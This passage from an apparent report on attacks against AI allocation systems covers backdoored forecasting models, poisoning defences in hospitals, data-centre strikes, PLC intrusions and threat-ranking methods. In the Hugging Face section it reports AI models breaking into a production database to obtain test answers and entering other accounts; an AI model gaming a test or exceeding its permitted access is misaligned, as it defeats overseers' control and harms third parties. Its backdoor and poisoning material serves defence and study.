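A forecasting error costs more at some hours than at others. Suppose a forecast underestimates demand by 50 kilowatt-hours at three in the morning, when extra power costs €0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Correcting the error costs €2.50. At seven in the evening, when power costs €0.40 per kilowatt-hour, correcting an underestimate of only 10 kilowatt-hours costs €4. The reversed price forecasts in Kortmann and Cramer's simulation were harmful for a similar reason. An operator who monitors only the average forecast error could therefore overlook an attack that causes smaller but more expensive errors.

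In one example, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The program didn't charge the batteries enough before the evening, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. Two of the voltage-control settings didn't change. If the operator couldn't limit car charging, the program found no workable schedule. Chen and colleagues say the real outcome would depend on how a utility has set up its network.

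The backdoor was hard to detect. On ordinary inputs, the model's forecasts were almost as accurate as those of a clean model. Two programs that look for unusual data did no better than chance. Simple physical checks exposed some of the older attacks, which showed solar power being generated at night, but found almost nothing wrong with GridTroj.

The simulation probably overstates the danger in some respects. The method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, so the results apply better to an attacker who supplies a finished model than to one who can only add false records to an archive. The attacker also needs access both during training and when the model is in use. The simulation carried out every decision automatically, whereas a human operator might have questioned an unusually sunny forecast.

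### The break-in at Hugging Face

When hospitals and utilities build a model, they usually start with a model, dataset or software that someone else has published. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used repository for all three, suffered an intrusion in July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

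Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were looking for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's production database. According to Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI later reported that during the incident the models had also entered one account at each of four other online services, and that in two of these accounts they only read data.

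The incident shows that intruders can get deep inside the systems of a company that supplies models to many others, though it wasn't a poisoning attack and neither company reported any effect on hospitals or electricity grids. Someone with a different goal might have tried to replace a popular model with a backdoored copy, but it is unclear whether the stolen credentials would have allowed it. Hugging Face itself is the source for the claim that nobody changed the public files. OpenAI has brought in outside security advisers to check its understanding of the incident.

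A hospital can detect a replaced file by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. This works only if the attacker can't also change the published checksum, and it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the developer's original file. Abtahi and colleagues point out that hospitals that develop their own AI still face this problem, because they usually rely on outside models and software. Their own staff can also poison the training data.

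### Tracing where records came from

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. Abtahi and colleagues recommend it as the main defence in the organ scenario and recommend a similar history of the model itself in the shared-model scenario, but they did not test either.

An insider who enters false data as part of the job leaves a normal history, so a hospital can't use provenance to determine whether a record is true. Provenance is mainly useful once an insider is suspected, because the hospital can then find everything that person entered, compare it with independent sources and remove it before training a new model. Without this history, the hospital might have to discard the whole archive.

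Hospitals could also search for suspiciously similar records, as Camacho and Conover did in Colombia. Privacy law complicates this because it requires comparing many patients' files. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European rules discourage such searches but do not forbid them, since both allow some use of patient data for running a health service or keeping it secure. A hospital would need to set up a formal procedure before it suspected an attack.

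### Comparing several models

Abtahi and colleagues prefer to detect poisoning by running several different models on the same case and having people examine patterns in the models' disagreements. They call this framework MEDLEY, which two of them had proposed in an earlier paper. For organ allocation, a hospital would compare a learned model with the MELD score and doctors' judgement. For triage, it would compare the current model with a version from before the crisis. A hospital that uses a vendor's model would compare it with models from other vendors.

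No one has yet shown that this works against poisoning in a hospital. Abtahi and colleagues describe all their configurations as theoretical and unvalidated, and they do not know how many false alarms to expect. Disagreement is common even without poisoning, and expert radiologists disagree on 3 to 5 per cent of cases. If two models assess 10,000 patients and normally disagree on 4 per cent of them, staff looking for a backdoor that affects five patients would have to find five suspicious disagreements among about 400 ordinary ones. This would be easier if all five patients were from the same small group.

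The comparison also fails if the models share a fault. Two models trained on the same poisoned archive could make the same mistake, even if different companies built them. A fixed formula such as MELD is useful here because false training records cannot change it. However, it would disagree fairly often with a good learned model, since the new model is meant to improve on the formula.

### Filtering and retraining

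Methods that search the training data or the finished model for backdoors have done poorly in tests on data stored in tables. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, planted backdoors in four types of model, using five datasets, and tried four well-known defences. Two of the defences detected none of the attacks. A third, which looks for unusual training records, missed more than 78 per cent of them even under the conditions least favourable to the attacker. The fourth, which tries to repair the model by removing parts of it and training it further, failed in more than 75 per cent of cases. The attackers had full access to the training data, so an insider who controls only a few records might be easier to catch.

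Other methods filter out suspicious records and train a new model on the rest. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) observes that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than genuine ones. Its method deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model, uses it to identify the likely poison, and trains a clean model without those examples. Some genuine examples are just as easy to learn, so a simple cut-off can't separate the two groups exactly. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) more cautiously tries to select a smaller clean set that still contains enough information. In a hospital, discarding doubtful records could remove those of patients with rare diseases, for whom the model already has too few examples.

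Continuing to train a poisoned model on clean data is less reliable. Souly and colleagues tried this with the model that switched to German. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. This suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a vendor's model. Abtahi and colleagues also cite research on backdoors designed to survive further training.

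The surest remedy is to train a new model only on records known to be clean, but it is hard to know which records those are. A hospital that keeps dated, unchangeable copies of its archive could use one from before the attacker had access, though it would lose the later data on newer treatments. A hospital that bought its model usually can't retrain it, because the vendor holds the original training data. It could ask the vendor to retrain the model, switch to another one, or return to a fixed formula while it waits.

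## Attacks on data centres and control equipment

An attacker who disables a data centre or control equipment can stop an allocation without knowing anything about the AI model. Even a hospital that has stopped trusting its model and returned to a fixed formula needs a computer to run the formula and a copy of the waiting list. Many organisations keep both in a data centre, a building full of computers that often serves hundreds of customers. An allocation system also needs equipment such as a valve, a circuit breaker or a payment network to carry out its decisions.

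Between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers hit data centres and control equipment in several countries. There is no evidence that any of them was aiming at an AI allocation system, but such systems rely on the same kinds of buildings and devices.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents computers and storage to banks, companies and government departments. In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Gulf. According to AWS, as reported in Chan (2026), *Iran's revenge*, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused more damage.

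Data centres have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these cannot stop a drone. Cooling units and generators are exposed, so an attacker can force a data centre offline without hitting the halls that contain the computers (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify the role of such centres in supporting US military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this claim. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, also claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Kahn reports that the US military used AWS for some work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. It is not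 publicly known whether the strikes affected that work.

On 24 March, AWS confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain after further drone attacks in the region. Journalists in the country could not open the government's portal for online procedures or several other services, according to Channels TV's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April, AWS lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took all its services there offline.

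In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. The site had already been offline for months, so the outage could not show whether the claim was true.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) adds that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and was still working on the other two UAE sites. AWS said that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. It is unclear how many lost data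 permanently.

### Interrupted payments and public services

In early March, customers of four large UAE banks had trouble using apps or phone banking. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank took 48 hours to restore its mobile service, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay had outages, and so did Careem, an app for ordering rides and food.

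The link to the strikes is fairly clear for some of these companies. EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose website went down, reported that services came back as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank did not give a cause, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) described the connection as unclear. But the central bank soon let banks use data centres abroad, which suggests that damage to local ones was at least part of the problem. The central bank's governor said banks and payment systems were working normally across the country. That statement could be consistent with the disruption if the banks' central records kept working but customers could not reach them through an app.

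None of the interrupted services is known to have been an AI system for allocating a public resource. Careem comes closest, since it has to divide a limited number of drivers among its customers. While the app was offline, it could not match drivers with customers, whatever method it used.

The bank outages show how an allocation can fail at the last step, when the money is paid out. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers with urgent business to visit a branch. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* notes that this was impractical for thousands of manual workers who receive their wages and send money home by phone. In Togo's phone-based Novissi programme, a similar outage could have left households without money even if the model had selected them correctly.

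### Why three zones were not enough

AWS groups its data centres into regions, such as the UAE or Bahrain, and splits each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with separate power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. According to Chan, the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. This makes it quick to copy data between them.

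The strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Many customers had planned for the loss of only one.

One problem is capacity. Suppose three equal zones each run at 60 per cent of their capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 per cent. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180 per cent. In general, n equal zones can survive the loss of k of them only if each normally runs at no more than

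1 − k/n

of its capacity. With three zones, that is 67 per cent to survive one failure and 33 per cent to survive two. Surviving two failures therefore takes three times as many computers as the normal workload needs, compared with one and a half times for a single failure.

A war also makes failures happen together. Suppose each zone has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same month is about

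3 × 0.01² ≈ 0.03 per cent,

or once in about 280 years. Now add a 1 per cent monthly chance of an attack that disables two zones together. The total rises to about 1.03 per cent, or once in eight years. Making each zone more reliable would barely change this figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the attack.

A distance of 100 kilometres between sites is enough to keep a fire from reaching both, but it offers little protection against drones that can cross the Gulf. Keeping data in a second region was not always enough either, because a company with one copy in the lost UAE zone and the other in Bahrain would have lost both. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

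Distant sites can still share a fault. In October 2025, a global cloud outage disrupted some Bahraini government systems, according to the country's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA, 2025), although nobody had attacked a building. Chan observes that earlier software failures at AWS caused problems around the world, whereas the effects of the drone strikes stayed mostly local. Protection from both would require distant sites that do not all depend on the same software.

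### A fire in a South Korean government data centre

An accident can do similar damage if enough services share a building. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery from the backup power supply caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for much of South Korea's government. Workers were moving such batteries away from the computers at the time.

The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to protect them. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later corrected the total to 709. People could not use mobile identity cards, postal banking or the main website for official documents, and some services were still offline weeks later.

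At least one of these services, a national website where families booked times at crematoria, allocated a scarce resource. When it went down, families had to contact crematoria directly. The crematoria still worked, but nobody could see all the free places at once. The website was an ordinary booking system, and there is no sign that it used AI.

The fire also destroyed an online drive where civil servants stored work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup, reportedly because it was too large. Many other systems had copies of their data elsewhere but no duplicate that could take over immediately.

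A benefits agency that loses its computers can eventually pay everyone if it has a safe copy of its records, but one that loses its only copy may have to ask every household to apply again, even if it has spare computers. The Korean government had to deal with both kinds of loss at once because so many different systems were in the same building.

An attacker who knows where the copies are kept can also hit both Daejeon and a backup site on the same night, whereas accidental battery fires are unlikely to start at both at once.

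### Wind and solar farms in Poland

The computers can also keep working while the equipment stops responding to their commands. On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into the control equipment of more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. In August 2026, the national cyber response team, CERT Polska, revealed that the attackers had hit a second, smaller heat and power plant.

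The attackers damaged devices that connected the wind and solar farms to the grid operator. The operator lost its remote link, but the farms kept producing electricity because the turbines and panels could run without it.

Grid dispatch depends on such links. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts, and a wind farm producing 80 shares it with another plant producing 40. The dispatch program orders the farm to cut its output to 60 megawatts. If the order never arrives, the line carries 120 megawatts. The operator could disconnect the farm at a substation further along the line, but that would remove all 80 megawatts when only 20 need to be cut. On most days the lost link might cause no trouble, which would make it easy to underestimate the harm the same attack could do when the lines are full.

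CERT Polska attributed the attack to Berserk Bear, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm. Both hacking groups are linked to Russia. AI was not the target in either account. The attack damaged the devices that would have carried the dispatch program's orders, rather than falsifying the measurements that the program uses, as the simulated attacks on state estimation did.

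### Water utilities and their controllers

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly control most industrial equipment. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that repeatedly runs a short fixed program to read sensors and switch motors or valves. In a simple water tower, the PLC might start a pump when the water falls to 3 metres and stop it at 5. An allocation system could send the PLC a new target, but the PLC operates the pump.

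If an attacker changes the water level at which a tower's pump starts from 3 metres to 1, the tower may run nearly empty before the pump starts. Each metre of water in the tower adds about a tenth of a bar of pressure to the pipes below. When pressure drops too far, dirty water can seep in through cracks, so officials may tell people to boil their water even if no one has found contamination.

In early August 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions aimed at these controllers, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026). The attackers were allegedly Iranian. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. The disruption appears to have been limited.

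Sabin also cites a newspaper report that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant at about the same time, leading to a four-day shutdown. The country's wider electricity supply was unaffected. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American cases, but basic facts about the British attack, including the type of plant, remain unknown.

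On 19 August, five US federal agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of attacks on Siemens controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who search for controllers that are exposed to the internet and poorly protected. The attackers then use scripts, written with AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory. The most frequent targets include the energy, water, food, chemical and manufacturing sectors.

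The agencies did not name the attackers but believe they are mainly studying their targets and testing methods so they can cause disruption later. The agencies also warned that other makers' controllers are at risk.

Some owners may not know that they are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote access. The agencies mainly advise owners to take controllers off the open internet, install security updates and restrict who can log in. These precautions are old, but small utilities often lack the staff and money for them. Sabin writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities a few years ago, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

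An attacker who controls a PLC may also be able to change what operators in the control room see. Brian Proctor, who heads the security testing company Frenos, told Greig that the danger is a process running "in a state nobody in the control room can see". If the controller reports that a nearly empty water tower is full, an allocation system may take the false reading as input and send water to another district instead.

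### AI as the attacker's tool

According to the federal warning, the attackers used AI to help them target controllers that ran ordinary programs. The agencies described no attack on a learned model. It is unclear whether AI-written scripts played any part in the earlier intrusions at water utilities.

The agencies said AI had "dramatically" reduced the time and expertise needed to write working attack scripts. Experts who spoke to Sabin agreed that AI saves attackers time but said it does not fundamentally change how they get in. Attackers once had to study manuals or buy the device they wanted to attack, but a model can now do much of the reading. Controllers that are unreachable from the internet are still much harder to attack.

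Frenos tested how well AI can plan such attacks by giving ten models information about simulated industrial targets and asking them to work out every step needed to reach a goal. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 per cent of the time. Among models with freely available weights, the best from outside the United States succeeded 36 per cent of the time and the best American one 5 per cent.

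The models only planned the attacks, so these figures do not measure how often an attack would work against a real utility. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. It also sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. But the test setup was fairly simple, and better tools might have raised the scores.

Operators now have less time to install an update after someone publishes a flaw. A utility that checks its controllers every six months can leave a flaw unpatched for almost that long. This delay was less dangerous when few people could write an attack for a particular controller.

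### Backups abroad and laws that keep data at home

When AWS's UAE sites failed, the company advised customers to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. This apparently worked for most customers. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another region but had to restore some missing data by hand from copies in its office.

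How much work an organisation can lose depends on how often it copies its files. If a benefits agency records 2,000 changes a day and makes copies once a week, it can lose up to 14,000 changes. Nightly copies limit the loss to 2,000. The agency also needs computers at the other site that can run the system, and staff who have practised the switch. Christian expects more companies to pay for this after the strikes, and suggests large ones could keep an emergency site with a different cloud provider.

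Distance is a minor technical obstacle for most allocation systems. Light takes about a twentieth of a second to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. A benefits office would not notice the delay, and even a traffic system with five seconds to set its green times could probably tolerate it. Devices that disconnect a damaged power line have to react within about a tenth of a second, so they make that decision locally.

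But a country that relies on computers abroad also relies on the cables that reach them. Kahn reports that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. The conflict threatened that route too.

The law can be a bigger obstacle to moving data. Many governments require banks, hospitals and public agencies to keep personal data inside the country, which protects it from foreign courts and intelligence services. As a result, some AWS customers could not legally move their data to a working region and had to wait for the local one to recover.

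Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UAE's central bank temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad, while other Gulf countries made no similar change. According to Unlock Blockchain, banks had to apply case by case and the permanent rules stayed the same. This kept the usual protection in place, but a bank that applies after a strike may no longer be able to reach the data it wants to move. A regulator could approve the foreign site in advance and let the bank switch it on only in an emergency.

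The copy would still have to leave the country before anything went wrong. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. This took a treaty between two friendly governments, which a hospital or a town could not arrange alone.

Encryption is a cheaper partial answer. The agency stores an encrypted copy abroad and keeps the key at home, so the foreign company holding the copy cannot read it. If the key is in the same building as the original data, a single strike could destroy both and make the backup useless. To run the system abroad, the agency would have to use the key there, so encryption works better for preserving records than for keeping a service going.

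### Manual operation

When attackers opened circuit breakers in Ukraine in 2015, the utilities sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and the power came back within hours. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the utilities still had people who knew how to use them. A utility that replaces its local crews with remote control saves money but can no longer restore power this way.

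It is harder to replace software that makes thousands of decisions. Suppose a benefits agency receives a applications a day, its staff can handle h by hand, and its software can handle c. After an outage of t days, the backlog is

(a − h) × t,

and clearing it after the software returns takes

(a − h) × t / (c − a) days.

If an agency receives 5,000 applications a day, can handle 1,000 by hand and has software that can process 6,000, a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 20,000 that takes another 20 days to clear. Doubling the number of staff who can work by hand would cut the backlog to 15,000, which would take 15 days to clear. Software that could process 10,000 applications a day would clear the original backlog in four days. Spare software capacity can therefore reduce delays for applicants more than extra staff during the outage.

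The agency could also use its few staff for the most urgent cases. But people who live near an office or can take a day off will find it easier to apply in person, as customers found when the UAE bank sent them to its branches. The agency might reach people more fairly by sending staff to poorer districts, but it would need to plan this before the outage.

Manual decisions also make some older attacks possible again. Staff working from paper cannot easily compare one household's answers with thousands of others, so falsified records like those in Colombia would be harder to spot. The agency could keep the paper forms and check them once the computers are restored.

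### Local fallback rules

Equipment can also follow a simple rule on its own when it loses contact with the allocation system. Traffic signals, for example, can switch to a fixed timetable. Drivers would probably wait much longer, as they did in the Cologne simulation, but this is far better than having no signals for a day.

A cash programme could pay last month's recipients the same amount again. New applicants would have to wait, and a few families who no longer qualified would be paid, but most of the money would go where the model would have sent it. The programme only needs a recent list of recipients at the bank or phone company that makes the payments.

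A fixed formula such as MELD is useful to a transplant service after an attack because a doctor can work out the score with a calculator. Britain's transplant benefit score is more complicated, but an ordinary laptop could run the calculation. The service would have more trouble replacing the current waiting list, because a patient's condition can change in a day.

A fallback rule works better if it fixes each recipient's percentage of the supply rather than the amount. In the hypothetical reservoir, the honest split gives the three towns 41.7, 33.3 and 25 units of water. Suppose the link to the valves fails and a drought then cuts the supply from 100 units to 80. If the valves were still set to deliver the original amounts, the total would exceed the supply by 20 units, and the town at the end of the pipe might get almost nothing. With fixed percentages, the towns would receive 33.3, 26.7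 and 20 units.

A bad fallback rule can give someone a reason to attack. If the valves switched to equal shares, each town would get 33.3 units, and Town C would gain 8.3 units by cutting the cable. Freezing the latest percentages removes that gain, but Town C could report a need of 60 the day before it cuts the cable and keep 40 units for as long as the outage lasts.

The operator can limit this by basing the fallback on each town's average over a year of reports. If Town C doubles its figure in only one month out of twelve, its average rises from 30 to 32.5 and its share from 25 per cent to 26.5 per cent. The other towns would lose a total of 1.5 units instead of 15. The averages need updating only occasionally, so the operator could check them against meter readings and store them in the valve controllers before anything fails.

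## How researchers rank the threats

The reservoir's operator may be able to afford monthly checks of the towns' reports or backup valve controls this year, but not both. Choosing between them means comparing frequent small frauds with sabotage that may never happen. Researchers have tried to make such comparisons with formulas, workshops and surveys. The resulting rankings rest mostly on expert judgement, because too few attacks on allocation systems have been recorded to rank the threats by counting them.

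### Expected loss and the attacker's gain

Most rankings start from the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of a successful attack × harm it would do.

Suppose that false reports have a yearly probability of 0.5 and do 10 units of harm, while a break-in at the valve controls has a probability of 0.01 and does 1,000. The expected harm is 5 units a year from false reports and 10 from a break-in, so the break-in ranks higher. But the operator can estimate the probability of false reports from past frauds and has no such record for break-ins. If the probability of a break-in could lie anywhere from 0.001 to 0.05, its expected harm could be anywhere from 1 to 50 units a year. Below a probability of 0.005, false reports would rank higher.

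The harm is also hard to estimate. In *AI Security Map*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) found that most surveys classify attacks on AI without describing the damage each could do in the real world. Their map connects attacks to harms but does not rank them.

Official guidance follows the same logic as the formula. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises two widely used documents. According to NIST's risk framework for AI, organisations have to set priorities because their resources are limited. The guidance in the international standard ISO 31000 is to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spend on protection in proportion to the expected harm.

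But spending in proportion can waste money. If a year of checks halved the false reports, the reservoir's operator would avoid 2.5 units of harm. If backup controls at the same price cut the expected loss from a break-in by only a tenth, the operator would avoid 1 unit. The operator should then pay for the checks, even though the break-in ranks higher.

A further difficulty is that attackers, unlike floods, choose their targets. An attacker who wants money can make a similar calculation:

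expected gain = chance of success × target value − cost.

An attacker's costs include preparation and the risk of punishment. Suppose a criminal could extort €1 million from a hospital, with a 10 per cent chance of success and a cost of €150,000. The expected result is a loss of €50,000, so a rational criminal would leave the hospital alone. If AI tools cut the cost to €60,000, the expected result is a gain of €40,000. The probability of an attack can therefore rise sharply even though nothing about the hospital has changed. If the hospital then halves the criminal's chance of success, the expected result is a loss again.

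### A workshop on future crime

In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues asked 31 people to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the police, defence and government, and seven from companies. They met for two days in February 2019 and worked in small mixed groups.

Each group rated the crimes on four criteria: the harm to victims, the criminal's profit, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. Profit could mean money or any other criminal aim, including terror, so it is close to target value. For each criterion, the groups sorted notes onto a grid with one place at each end and four in the middle. This made them pick out the extreme cases and spared them arguing about the order of the average ones.

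The organisers standardised the ratings and combined them into one score:

score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit).

The first sum represents the crime's likelihood of success, and the second represents its harm. A crime that gets 3 for harm and −1 for likelihood scores −1. Under this method, great harm cannot make up for a low likelihood, whereas in a calculation of expected loss, a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability. The workshop's method would probably have ranked the reservoir break-in below the false reports.

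Six of the 18 crimes were in the group of highest concern. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first overall. The group also included disrupting AI-controlled systems, for example to cause power failures, traffic gridlock or a breakdown in food supplies. Participants rated this crime high for harm, profit and difficulty of defeat, but lower for achievability, because an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it.

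Data poisoning was in the middle group. Participants thought it could be harmful and profitable but hard to achieve, since trusted data sources are difficult to change and many people check them. Exploiting biases in existing algorithms, such as gaming a video site's recommendations, was in the lowest group. Of the threats listed, this is the closest to exploiting an objective, and participants noted that it was already widespread and often legal.

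The low achievability ratings fit outsiders better than insiders, because Colombia's municipal officials and Germany's transplant doctors already had the access that participants considered hard to get. The low ranking of bias exploitation also looks doubtful for allocation systems, given that JPMorgan had to return $125 million in profits from bids that mostly followed the rules.

Caldwell and colleagues advise treating crimes in the same group as about equally worrying. They acknowledge that some of the crimes were vaguely defined and that current events, such as worries about election interference, influenced the participants.

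### Scoring one system at a time

An operator cannot tell from a general list what to fix in a particular system. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) therefore presents a method for scoring the attacks that one type of attacker could make on one learned model. The method is for engineers who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on AI.

The engineers answer questions such as how easily the attacker could alter the model's inputs or training data. A program converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the ones that matter for a given attack, so a single zero rules it out. After rescaling, this gives the attack's feasibility. The program then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments and calculates

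score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact.

If an attack can happen both digitally and physically, the program combines the two likelihoods.

The impact depends on how severe the engineers consider each kind of harm. The formula printed in the paper would make the score fall as the harm gets worse, which contradicts the explanation beside it. The intended formula is probably

impact = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…,

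where each s is the severity of one harm. Two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 then give an impact of 0.9. With a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9, the attack scores about 6.5 out of 10.

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, two of which allocate a limited resource. One steers traffic in a mobile phone network, and the other decides which areas a satellite's beams serve. In both cases the imagined attacker controls a group of infected devices. The table shows the highest score for each kind of attack.

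| Attack | Mobile network | Satellite beams |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Manipulated inputs | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Overloading the model to slow it down | 3.4 | 6.1 |

Poisoning ranks first for the mobile network because its model may retrain on traffic from phones, so an attacker would not have to break into an archive. The satellite's model could also learn from false traffic, but manipulated inputs rank first there. The engineers' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot check why the order differs.

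A ranking can also change once the operator acts on it. In a third system, which scores product reviews, manipulated inputs ranked first, with a threat score of 6.0. When Shapira and colleagues assumed that engineers had retrained the model on such inputs, their score dropped to 1.8, below the 2.8 for an attack that slows the system down.

The scores look more precise than they are. The success rates come from academic experiments, and 56 per cent of the publications concern computer vision. A language model extracted the figures, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. The formula also leaves out what the attacker would gain, so an attack that is easy and harmful gets a high score even if nobody has a reason to carry it out.

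### Priority without much evidence

The hypothetical health care attacks constructed by Abtahi and colleagues come with separate ratings for how long detection would take, how well research supports the scenario and how urgently hospitals should act. These are the ratings for the four that involve allocation or a widely shared model:

| Scenario | Estimated time to detection | Confidence | Priority |
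|---|---|---|---|
| Organ allocation | 3–5 years | Low | Critical |
| Crisis triage | More than 1 year | Low | Critical |
| Operating room scheduling | 3–6 months | Medium | High |
| Model shared by many hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium | Critical |

Abtahi and colleagues give the highest priority to the two scenarios in which the system directly decides who gets an organ or a ventilator, but these also have the weakest evidence. Both are rated low confidence, which means that the researchers extrapolated from other fields with considerable uncertainty. None of the eight scenarios is rated high confidence, which would have required direct support from studies relevant to health care.

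A threat can rank high even when confidence in its probability is low, because the probability could lie in a wide range and the possible harm is large. Slow detection adds to the harm. An attack that harms 30 patients a year and goes unnoticed for four years harms 120, while one that harms 100 a year but is detected after four months harms about 33. But the detection times are also expert estimates, so they cannot make up for the lack of evidence about how likely an attack is.

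Weak evidence for a threat matters less when the defence against it is useful for other reasons. For crisis triage, the main recommendation is to let staff override the model. Hospitals would want this even if nobody poisoned the data, because the model could be wrong by accident. An expensive defence that works only against poisoning would need better evidence.

### Surveys of experts

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks of every kind, using a three-round Delphi study. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. This method lets people learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

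For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons at 21 per cent. With practical, cost-effective measures, they put it at 12 per cent.

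The category behind these figures covers attackers' use of AI as a tool, including for biological weapons and autonomous drones as well as malware, so the figures are of little help in judging attacks on allocation systems in particular. The survey's ratings by sector are somewhat more relevant. Experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed to AI risks overall. They also rated health care as highly vulnerable, but mainly to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

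The top four risks were nearly tied for severity. Three averaged 3.49 out of 5, and the fourth averaged 3.47. The ranking also depended on the question asked. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th when the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

Former officials tend to put utilities first. Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-assisted cyberattack might look like, and several pointed to water and electricity. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, listed utilities, communications, health care, and logistics and travel. The interviews were informal, so they show what experienced people worry about but not how common their views are.

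### What makes a target valuable

An attacker who wants disruption may look first at how many people a system serves. But the number who can manage without it, and the time it takes to restore, can matter more. A rough measure is

disruption = people served × share without a substitute × days to recover.

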